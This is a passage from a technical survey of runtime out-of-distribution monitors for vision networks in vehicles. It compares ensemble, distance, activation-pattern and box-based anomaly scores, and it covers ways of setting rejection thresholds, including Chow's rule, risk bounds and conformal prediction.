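If one network assigns 99% probability to a person and another assigns 99% to a car, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06. The average of the two predictions is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any of them. Schotschneider and colleagues describe how a monitor can leave dropout on in operation, run the same image through the network several times and measure how much the predictions vary. The method requires a network with dropout layers.

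Both methods require much more computation. An ensemble of ten networks multiplies training, memory and computation by ten. Ten dropout passes need no extra networks, but a processor that handles 15 images per second, like the drone's, would handle only 1.5 if it ran the passes one after another. Confining dropout to the last few layers avoids most of the extra computation, because the earlier layers then have to run only once. Neither method helps when all the versions make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they were trained on the same images. For example, ten networks without a class for animals might all classify the tiger as a person.

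### Distances in feature space

Feature monitors compare h with the feature vectors of the training images. The best-known method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which also served to combine simple image properties such as brightness and edges. To fit it, engineers run the training images through the network, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and estimate a single covariance matrix Σ for the spread around these averages. At run time, the anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

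d²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

For a class with its average at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, d² is 16/4 = 4 at the point (4, 0) and 4/4 + 4/1 = 5 at (2, 2). The point (4, 0) is closer to the class by this measure, with a distance of 2 against 2.24, although its Euclidean distance is larger, 4 against 2.83. The first feature varies more among the training images, so a deviation of 4 in it is only two standard deviations. A deviation of 2 in the second feature is also two standard deviations, and (2, 2) deviates by one standard deviation in the first feature as well.

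The distance assumes that each class forms one roughly Gaussian cloud and that these clouds all have the same shape. Suppose the training cars appear only from the front or from the side, and form two clusters at −5 and 5 along some feature. An input at their average, 0, would get the best possible score even though no training cars are there. Cheng and colleagues warn against assuming Gaussian values without evidence. For a Gaussian, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, but Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only 89%.

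The method is harder to fit when there are many classes and features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it missed 87.4% of the unfamiliar images and had an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. They attribute this to the number of classes. The choice of network also matters, since the same method reached an AUROC of 0.71 on MobileNet, a smaller network for the same classes. *SABRE* (2026) states that a later correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, gives better results on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training classes.

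A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Fitting consists of storing the feature vector of every training image. At run time, the monitor finds the k-th closest stored vector, h₍k₎, and uses the distance to it as the score:

s(x) = ‖h − h₍k₎‖

An input between the two clusters of cars now gets a high score because all the stored cars are far from it. Choosing k larger than 1 prevents a single odd training image from giving nearby inputs a low score.

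The drawbacks are storage and search time. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so with 768 features per image and four bytes per number, the stored vectors take up 3.9 gigabytes. *TriScore* (2026) gives 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes for four networks. Engineers can store fewer vectors, but rare training images may then lose their nearest neighbours and look unfamiliar.

### Stored activation patterns and boxes

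Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, developed monitors that record exactly which internal states occurred in training. One version represents each monitored neuron as a bit, 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. During fitting, the monitor stores every bit pattern that the training images produce. At run time, it computes the Hamming distance (the number of differing bits) between the new pattern and each stored one, and rejects the prediction if the smallest distance exceeds κ.

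Suppose the stored patterns are 10110 and 11100, and a new image produces 10011. This pattern differs from the first in two places and from the second in four, so a monitor with κ = 1 rejects the image and one with κ = 2 accepts it. Cheng and colleagues explain how a binary decision diagram, a compressed data structure, makes it possible to check whether a pattern is in the set in time proportional to the number of neurons. Others compare the patterns directly on a graphics processor.

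Reducing each neuron's value to one bit loses information. Values of 0.01 and 50 both count as active, so the monitor can't detect the unusually large values that ReAct clips. The number of possible patterns also doubles with each added neuron. Forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion patterns, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them, so engineers have to choose which neurons to monitor and how much deviation to tolerate.

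Box monitors keep the values. For each neuron i, they store the lowest and highest value that occurred in training, with a small margin δ:

m_i = min h_i − δ and M_i = max h_i + δ

The monitor rejects a prediction if any neuron's value falls outside its range. Together, the ranges form a box in feature space. In the two-dimensional example above, the box might run from −4 to 4 in one direction and from −2 to 2 in the other. The monitor would then accept the corner (4, 2), which is extreme in both features and may be far from any training image.

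Smaller boxes reduce this problem. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues describe a version by Henzinger and others that groups each class's training vectors into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It adds clusters until another brings little improvement. At run time, the monitor accepts a prediction if the features lie inside any box of the predicted class.

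Unlike the other scores, boxes can support a formal proof. Verifying a whole perception network is rarely feasible, but engineers may be able to prove that no feature vector inside the box makes the last few layers produce an unsafe output. The monitor then checks during operation that the vector is inside the box. The proof does not cover the earlier layers, which might map an image of a tiger to features typical of a person.

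A single outlier among the training images can stretch a box considerably. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the training images a network misclassifies are often such outliers. Their ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They fitted boxes with and without the misclassified images and compared the results in 54 scenarios, which combined two types of network with 27 sets of new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks.

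Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall, the share of the network's errors that the monitor rejected, from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision, the share of rejections in which the network was wrong, rounded to 0.68 both times, though it was very slightly worse according to a statistical test. The gain in recall is small but consistent, and it requires only a filter on the training set. Even so, the improved monitor missed nearly a quarter of the errors, and about a third of the predictions it rejected were correct.

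Hashemi and colleagues replaced the hard limits with a count of neurons in their usual range. For each class, they computed the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on the training data. At run time, the monitor counts the neurons whose activations are within two standard deviations of their means for the predicted class, and rejects the prediction if there are too few. Although this method ignores all correlations between neurons, it did about as well as the clustered boxes on most datasets and clearly better on CIFAR-10.

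They also compared layers, using a network that had learned only some of the ten digits. Monitoring the fifth of its eight layers caught 44.6% of the unfamiliar digits, monitoring the eighth caught 73.5%, and monitoring the last four together caught 80.0%. However, Schotschneider and colleagues cite work on laser-scanner data in which earlier layers were more useful for finding missed objects.

### How training affects the monitor

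These monitors use the network's logits and features, so they also depend on how well the network has been trained. In the study that limited ODIN's tuning, Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 (VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of Wide ResNet). They saved each network after every tenth epoch, or pass through the training set, and tested three monitors on every saved version. The monitors were maximum softmax probability, ODIN and OpenMax, which models how far the outputs for each class normally stray from their average and shifts probability from poorly fitting classes to an additional "unknown" class.

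When the unfamiliar images were shrunken ImageNet photographs, the AUROC rose almost in a straight line with the network's accuracy. The relation was looser for house numbers and absent for random noise. On noise, the most accurate version of VGG16 gave an AUROC of 0.33 with maximum softmax probability and below 0.06 with ODIN and OpenMax, so the monitors usually rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise stimulated the network more strongly than the training images did. Versions with 85% to 92% accuracy did not have this problem, and the researchers attribute its later appearance to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. The other three networks did not have this problem.

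Their earlier study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, compared training procedures. Randomly altering the training images raised a DenseNet's accuracy from 89.8% to 93.1%, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.82 to 0.85. Adjusting the learning rate as well raised them to 94.6% and 0.87. However, the most accurate versions of the networks missed more unfamiliar images at a fixed operating point. The researchers suspected overfitting, but noted that the two datasets share some classes, so some of the images treated as unfamiliar belonged to classes the networks had been trained on.

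The monitors' performance also varied a lot between nearly identical networks, which is more troubling for a safety engineer. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 0.10 on the ImageNet photographs and 0.20 on house numbers. Poor settings can't fully explain this, because maximum softmax probability has no settings and its AUROC varied too. A team that retrains its network therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the accuracy is unchanged.

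It is less clear how far the link between accuracy and detection extends to other scores. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that earlier surveys of many pretrained networks mostly tested maximum softmax probability or a few other basic scores.

### Current methods and their running cost

No score has emerged as the best. *CORE* compared strong and weak methods from five families on five combinations of network and training set, and found none reliably ahead. The performance of feature-based scores varied widely between combinations. Rankings also change with image size.

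Much recent work therefore combines scores. *CORE* puts a confidence score and a score computed from a residual part of the features on the same scale and adds them, so that a strong signal from either can trigger an alarm. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scores with clipped features and reports better results than any existing post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. That comparison comes from the paper that introduces the method, and Cheng and colleagues caution that combined scores do not always perform best.

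Older ideas such as the box monitor remain competitive. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the monitor's yes-or-no output with a score for how far the features lie outside the box. On unfamiliar images that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, it performed as well as nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, its basic form did worse than both.

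Running costs differ far more clearly than accuracy does:

| Monitor | Extra work per image | Extra data to store |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | almost none | none |
| Energy | one sum over the classes | none |
| ReAct with energy | clipping, then the last layer again | one ceiling |
| ODIN | one backward and one forward pass | none |
| Ensemble of M networks | M − 1 forward passes | M − 1 networks |
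| Monte Carlo dropout | several full or partial passes | none |
| Mahalanobis | one distance per class | class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | a search through the training features | all the training features |
| Activation patterns | a check against the stored patterns | the patterns |
| Boxes | two comparisons per neuron and box | two limits per neuron and box |

ODIN can be hard to run in a vehicle because it needs a backward pass, which chips built only to run trained networks may not support. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) also lists ODIN among the methods with substantial overhead, along with a Mahalanobis variant that computes a distance to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper's own method needs only 0.29 billion operations per batch and 0.04 megabytes of storage. *TriScore* took 65.4 seconds to run a CIFAR-10 benchmark, and the nearest-neighbour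 search took 5.8 times as long.

These timings are a poor guide to delays on the road. *TriScore* ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* timed batches of 200 images, while a car has to judge each frame as it arrives. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels another 1.4 metres if its monitor takes an extra tenth of a second. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to real conditions. It timed a monitoring network and a smaller copy on a Jetson Nano, a low-power computer common in robots, using 1,000 images stored on the device. Comparable measurements for the scores in the table are scarce, so engineers have to time those scores on the hardware they intend to use.

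## The rejection threshold

A runtime monitor rejects an input when its anomaly score exceeds the rejection threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues point out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that engineers can find it. Engineers can choose a threshold by weighing the consequences of errors against those of rejections, or by setting a limit on the error rate or on false alarms.

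### Weighing errors against rejections

The oldest rejection rule comes from character recognition. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best possible rule.

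Suppose a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, accepting it leads to an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Rejecting always costs c. The monitor should therefore accept when

1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.01, one error is as bad as 100 rejections, and the monitor accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 99%. It would reject the pixel that the network labelled "person" with a probability of 93.6%. For the anomaly score 1 − p, the rejection threshold is c. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) restricts c to values below 0.5. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the monitor would never reject anything if c were 0.5 or higher.

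Errors often differ in severity. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) accounts for this by comparing the loss from a rejection with the expected loss from the best available label. Suppose road and person are the only classes, and the loss is 1 for mistaking a person for road, 0.1 for mistaking road for a person, and 0.01 for a rejection. The monitor should then accept "road" only if its probability is at least 99%, where the expected loss is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, but it can accept "person" from 90%, where the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

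Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, so engineers could calculate it without labels. If tightening c from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 3% of all inputs to the rejections, each of those inputs had a 1% to 2% chance of being misclassified, so the change removes errors on 0.03% to 0.06% of all inputs.

All of this assumes that p is the true probability of a correct prediction, but a network's confidence rarely matches that probability. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for several networks on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had a gap of 9.4 percentage points because it was underconfident. The older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate and had a gap of 3.8 points. Under Chow's rule, underconfidence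 causes needless rejections, and overconfidence lets too many errors through.

Temperature scaling is the usual fix. It divides the logits by a constant T, as ODIN does, but engineers choose T on labelled images so that confidence matches accuracy. This cut ConvNeXt's average gap to 1.6 points, which may still be too large when c = 0.01, because the rule must then distinguish a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds tied to the classes instead.

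No such repair helps with an object from an unknown class, such as the tiger, because Chow assumed that all classes are known in advance. The true value of p for an object like this is 0.

Someone also has to choose a value for c, and meaningful costs can be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages. Franc and colleagues add that the two costs may be in different units, as injuries and minutes of delay are.

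### Setting a limit on risk

A limit on the error rate avoids the question of costs. Coverage is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw a risk-coverage curve, engineers sort labelled test predictions from least to most suspect and compute the risk for every possible cut-off. Suppose there are ten predictions, and the sixth, ninth and tenth in this order are wrong:

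| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

To get the highest coverage while keeping risk at or below 15%, the threshold should be set between the eighth and ninth scores. Risk does not always rise with coverage. Accepting only six predictions would exceed the 15% limit, although accepting eight would not. Some requirements cannot be met at all. On street images, Henriksson reduced the risk (1 minus IoU) to 0.05 by cutting coverage to 62%, but no threshold could reduce it to 0.02.

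Franc and colleagues prove that three ways of stating the goal lead to the same kind of rule. Engineers can fix the cost of a rejection, ask for the highest coverage at a given risk, or ask for the lowest risk at a given coverage. In each case the best monitor rejects a prediction when its expected loss exceeds some threshold, and only the value of the threshold differs. (If many inputs tie exactly at the threshold, the monitor may have to accept some of them at random to hit the target.)

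The proof also doesn't require scores to be true probabilities. They only have to rank inputs by expected loss, because engineers can set the threshold from the labelled predictions. Reporting 99.9% where 95% would be right does no harm if the network's ranking is correct.

### A guarantee on the error rate

The risk measured on a sample is only an estimate, and it becomes too optimistic when engineers pick the threshold that looks best on the same sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with a search that returns both a threshold and an upper bound on the true risk. Engineers choose a target risk r* and a small probability δ that the bound is wrong. The search then runs as follows:

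1. Take m labelled images that played no part in training the network, and sort them by the network's confidence.
2. Place a trial threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n images that the monitor would accept and the e errors among them.
3. Solve the equation Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k for b, where j runs from 0 to e, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n, and k is log₂ m, rounded up. If the true risk were higher than b, a sample with so few errors would have a probability below δ/k.
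4. If b is below r*, move the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, move it to accept fewer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining half of the list until k trials are complete, and return the last threshold with its bound b.

The search divides δ by k because it tries k thresholds. Each trial has at most a δ/k chance of giving a wrong result, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. The bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ for whichever threshold the search selects.

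A stricter target requires many more images. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.001, k is 13. If the network makes no mistakes on the accepted images, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.001/13, and b falls to 1% at n = 943. For a risk of one in a million, the monitor would have to accept about ten million labelled images with no mistakes by the network.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001 throughout. On CIFAR-10, they set the threshold with about 5,000 images and tested it on 5,000 others. The network alone was right 93.5% of the time. With a target risk of 1%, the monitor accepted 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 and about 25,000 images each for setting and testing the threshold. The monitor accepted 48.8% of the test images with a 5% target and 25.9% with a 2% target. When they counted a prediction as correct if the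 right class was among the network's top five, the monitor accepted 59.4% with the 2% target, but a car that has to act on one label can't use that rule.

The bound is valid for any confidence score, though a poor score reduces coverage. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the accepted predictions had an error rate of 10% with maximum softmax probability and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. If the score ranks predictions very badly, the search may end with a bound far from the target, so engineers have to check the bound itself.

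The procedure counts all errors alike, which is a more serious limitation for road use. With a guaranteed risk of 1%, all the errors could be missed pedestrians. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave separate control of false positives and false negatives to later work.

### A guarantee on false alarms

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching statistical guarantees to any score, can limit false alarms without any labelled errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a version for outliers. Engineers collect n familiar images that they did not use to build the score, compute the score of each, and choose a false alarm rate a, counting every rejected familiar image as a false alarm. The rejection threshold is

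the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest of the n scores

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and a = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest score, and a new familiar image exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets the OOD threshold of its safety filter by the same rule.

The proof assumes only that the 999 old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take each of the 1,000 ranks. It triggers a false alarm only if it ranks in the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The result holds for any distribution of scores and any network, however complex.

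The rule places no limit on misses. A monitor that scored images at random would satisfy the guarantee while rejecting only 5% of images of any kind, including tigers.

The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. A team has only one set, and its false alarm rate will be somewhat higher or lower. For a = 10% and 1,000 calibration images, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* puts the usual range at 8% to 12%. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) argue that this average doesn't help a team with an "unlucky" set. They construct stricter thresholds that hold for a chosen share of teams, say 95%, but sometimes catch fewer outliers. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calculates how many calibration samples such a guarantee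 requires. In its example, the designer aims to cover about 95% of cases to be 95% sure of covering at least 90%.

### One false alarm in a million frames

At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of one in a million means one false alarm every 9.3 hours on average. That is hardly an extravagant wish for a car that brakes when its monitor rejects a frame. But the conformal rule can deliver it only if the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ is no larger than n, because there are only n scores to choose from. This requires

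(n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ 1/a − 1

For a = 0.000001, n must be at least 999,999. With fewer images, no finite threshold provides the guarantee, so the monitor could meet it only by never rejecting anything. Even with 999,999 images, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one unusual image can determine it.

The true false alarm rate can differ proportionally more from its average at a target of one in a million than at 5%. If the threshold is the highest of 999,999 scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds one in a million is (1 − 0.000001)⁹⁹⁹ ⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. To be 95% sure that it doesn't, a team needs about three million images.

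A camera records 999,999 frames in just over nine hours, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. A puddle or a dirty lens that raises one frame's score will also raise the next few hundred, so these frames are not exchangeable with a frame from a later drive. If frames ten seconds apart are roughly independent, engineers can use one frame in 300, and the required recording grows to about 2,800 hours. Frames from the same afternoon still share their weather and camera, so the recording must also cover many days and places.

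Assuming a shape for the distribution of scores would reduce the data needed to set the threshold. If the scores were Gaussian, one in a million would exceed a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Cheng and colleagues prefer Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't assume a shape but needs a threshold of 1,000 standard deviations to guarantee the same rate. A monitor with that threshold would miss nearly all out-of-distribution inputs.

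### When the distribution shifts

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound and the conformal rule both rest on the assumption that the images used to set the threshold are a fair sample of those the system will encounter, but a monitor is meant for cases where they are not.

Even a few unfamiliar inputs can push the risk above its limit. Suppose a monitor accepts 78.6% of familiar images with a risk of 1%. If 20 out of 1,000 images show objects of unknown classes and the monitor accepts half of those, it accepts about 770 of the 980 familiar images, with 7.7 errors on average, and ten unfamiliar ones, all of which the network misclassifies. The risk rises to 17.7 out of 780, or 2.3%. The calibration data contained none of the unknown objects, so no one could have predicted this increase from it.

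The conformal guarantee still holds after this change because it covers only familiar images, and the 980 are as familiar as before. It fails when the ordinary images change. If the threshold was calibrated over a month of dry weather, the first rain may push half of all scores above it, even if the network still recognises every pedestrian.

Recalibrated probabilities fail in a similar way. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet images and then tested it on images corrupted at five levels of severity. The correction helped under mild corruption, but for EVA, another recent network, it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two most severe levels. EVA started out underconfident, so the correction raised its confidence. Severe corruption also raised its confidence relative to its accuracy, and the two effects together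 made it overconfident.

The false alarm rate can also meet its guarantee overall but exceed it under some conditions. If half the calibration images show daylight and half show night, an overall false alarm rate of 5% could mean 1% by day and 9% by night. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes how to correct this by computing a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs its own n calibration images, and engineers can only define groups by conditions the system can recognise while it runs.

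### Accepting 95% of familiar inputs

Most papers avoid these questions by using the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Dang and colleagues found the literature vague about the reason for this choice, beyond the aim of processing a high proportion of familiar inputs correctly. The 95% threshold is as good as any other for comparing scores, but it is a poor setting for a camera. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, and rejecting 5% of them would cause 5,400 false alarms.

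False alarms also far outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example with one unfamiliar frame in 10,000. Even if one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor catches 95% of those, an hour of video contains 108 unfamiliar frames, of which the monitor catches about 103, and 107,892 familiar ones, of which it rejects about 5,395. Only 103 of 5,498 alarms are right, or 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar frames, t the share of these that the monitor catches and a the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

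πt / (πt + (1 − π)a)

Assuming a 95% detection rate is also optimistic. At this setting on ImageNet, ReAct caught about 69% of unfamiliar images, which would lower the share of correct alarms to 1.4%.

At a catch rate of 95%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. Raising the threshold to that point also lowers the catch rate, usually by a lot. Waiting for several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms, but it helps less when neighbouring frames share their errors.

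Whether a 1.9% share is acceptable depends on how the system reacts to a rejection. By Chow's argument, if the loss is 1 for accepting an unfamiliar frame and 0 for accepting a familiar one, rejecting these frames lowers the average loss as long as the loss from a rejection is below 0.019. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but emergency braking on a motorway almost certainly wouldn't.

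Statisticians can also limit the share of false alarms directly. Bates and colleagues convert each score into a conformal p-value, which is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that few familiar images look as strange as the one being tested. For a batch of m images and a tolerated share q of false alarms, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iq/m, and rejects the images with the i smallest p-values. With q = 10%, rejecting a single image out of 1,000 requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which takes at least 9,999 calibration images.

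All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers this problem. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee still holds on average. This isn't true of other tests, such as Fisher's, which pools the evidence from a whole batch to decide whether it contains any outliers. In their example, Fisher's test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate rises to 20.5% when there are three times as many test images as calibration images. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is still a poor fit for a car, because it tests a batch at a time and the car can't wait for the batch to fill.

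### Choosing the data for tuning

Engineers who know what might go wrong could tune the threshold on examples of it. Dang and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. They counted a rejection as correct if the network's prediction was wrong, whatever the image showed, and as a false alarm if the prediction was right.

They combined three datasets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers) with two networks and four scores: maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and clustered boxes. They tested each of the resulting 24 monitors against nine threats. Three were datasets with new classes, three were changes to the image (brightness, blur and coarse pixels), and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail.

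For every monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat to come
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

Tuning the threshold on familiar images alone is possible because the networks make mistakes on 7% to 27% of them. Each test set consisted of familiar images and one threat, and shared no images with the tuning set.

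The researchers first looked for the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In 116 of the 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every input. This can happen when most predictions in the tuning set are wrong. If 900 out of 1,000 are wrong, for example, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.947. A far more useful monitor that catches 810 of the errors and rejects only ten correct predictions has an F1 of 0.942.

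The g-mean avoids this problem. It is the square root of recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0 and so a g-mean of 0, while the useful monitor gets 0.9. Dang and colleagues also tried to fix F1 by duplicating examples until errors and correct predictions were roughly balanced. Using balanced F1 generally caught more errors than using the g-mean, but also raised more false alarms.

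The threshold worked best when the researchers tuned it on the threat the monitor would later face, but that is little help against threats nobody foresees. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set did not make up for leaving out the relevant one. It improved results when the researchers tuned with balanced F1 and worsened them when they tuned with the g-mean. Without knowledge of the threat, the best option was to tune on familiar images alone with the g-mean. Compared with adding the other eight threats and tuning with balanced F1, this gave a better g-mean on the test sets and no significant difference in F1. When the tuning set included all nine threats, the relevant one had so little weight that the results were not significantly different from those without it.

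A version of the 95% rule that accepts 95% of correct predictions had worse F1, g-mean and recall than tuning with the g-mean, for all four tuning sets, though its precision and specificity were higher.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the threshold. A Mahalanobis monitor guarded a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 against one type of adversarial attack. Its AUROC was 0.848 in every row of this table, since the score never changed:

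| Tuning set | Tuned with | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | balanced F1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Familiar and this threat | balanced F1 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Familiar and other threats | balanced F1 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Familiar | g-mean | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Familiar and this threat | g-mean | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Familiar and other threats | g-mean | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

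The same monitor misses 3% of the errors in the first row and 39% in the last. Dang and colleagues chose this example for its large differences, so the differences are smaller in most cases. They attribute the result in the last row to the variety of the eight other threats. The monitor gave high anomaly scores to many altered images that the network classified correctly, and choosing the threshold by g-mean raised it to avoid rejecting them.

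The study's thresholds suit its test sets better than they would suit use on the road. The g-mean weights recall and specificity equally no matter how rare errors are, and even the best-informed threshold in the table rejects more than a quarter of correct predictions. An engineer could follow the advice to tune on familiar images but set a much lower limit on false alarms. The pool of other threats was also broad, and Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower selection, close to the threats expected for a particular system, might work better.

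### Thresholds that adapt in operation

A threshold that follows changing conditions could avoid a flood of alarms at the first rain. If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives each calibration image x the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which says how much more common such images have become. Suppose half the calibration images show daylight and half show night, but the car now drives at night 90% of the time. Each night image gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each daylight image a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the threshold moves to the matching point of the weighted scores. For images in general, the ratio requires estimates of how probable an image is, and density models got this badly wrong for house numbers. Reweighting also can't create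 what the calibration set lacks. If it contains no snow, no choice of weights will prepare the threshold for snow.

Other methods keep the threshold fixed and adjust the network's confidence for each image. One sets the temperature from the energy of the logits, and another from the image's distance to familiar images in feature space. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested such methods on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners or photographs from new places, and trained 420 networks. The specialised methods did not reliably beat simpler ones. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration set helped most. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. A monitor that follows Chow's rule and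 is better calibrated for rain may therefore raise more false alarms, or make more errors, on a dry road.

An adaptive threshold can also use the monitor's own alarms as feedback. After each frame, the monitor updates the threshold ε by

ε ← ε + η(A − a)

where A is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, a is the intended alarm rate and η sets the speed. With a = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.95η, and each accepted frame lowers it by 0.05η, so over a long drive about 5% of frames trigger an alarm whatever the camera sees.

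This stability is dangerous because the update responds in the same way to a harmless new camera and to a network that has stopped recognising pedestrians, since both raise the scores. Suppose η is 0.001, the threshold is 0.5, and the car enters fog in which every frame scores 0.9. The monitor rejects 30 frames a second, and each second raises the threshold by 0.0285. After 14 seconds, it begins to accept the foggy frames. On an ordinary road, the update lowers the threshold until 5% of frames trigger alarms again.

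Feedback on actual errors would be safer, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a perception system has no ground truth to check its predictions against while it runs. Switching between a few thresholds, such as one for day and one for night, avoids the drift because engineers can fix and test each one beforehand. The system then needs a reliable way to detect which condition applies, and a fallback for when none does.

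## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A monitor can be designed to reject unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions. In 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* treated these as two related problems. Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that only wrong predictions matter for safety. A misread image can cause an accident whether or not the network was trained on similar ones, so they want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

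### Model scope

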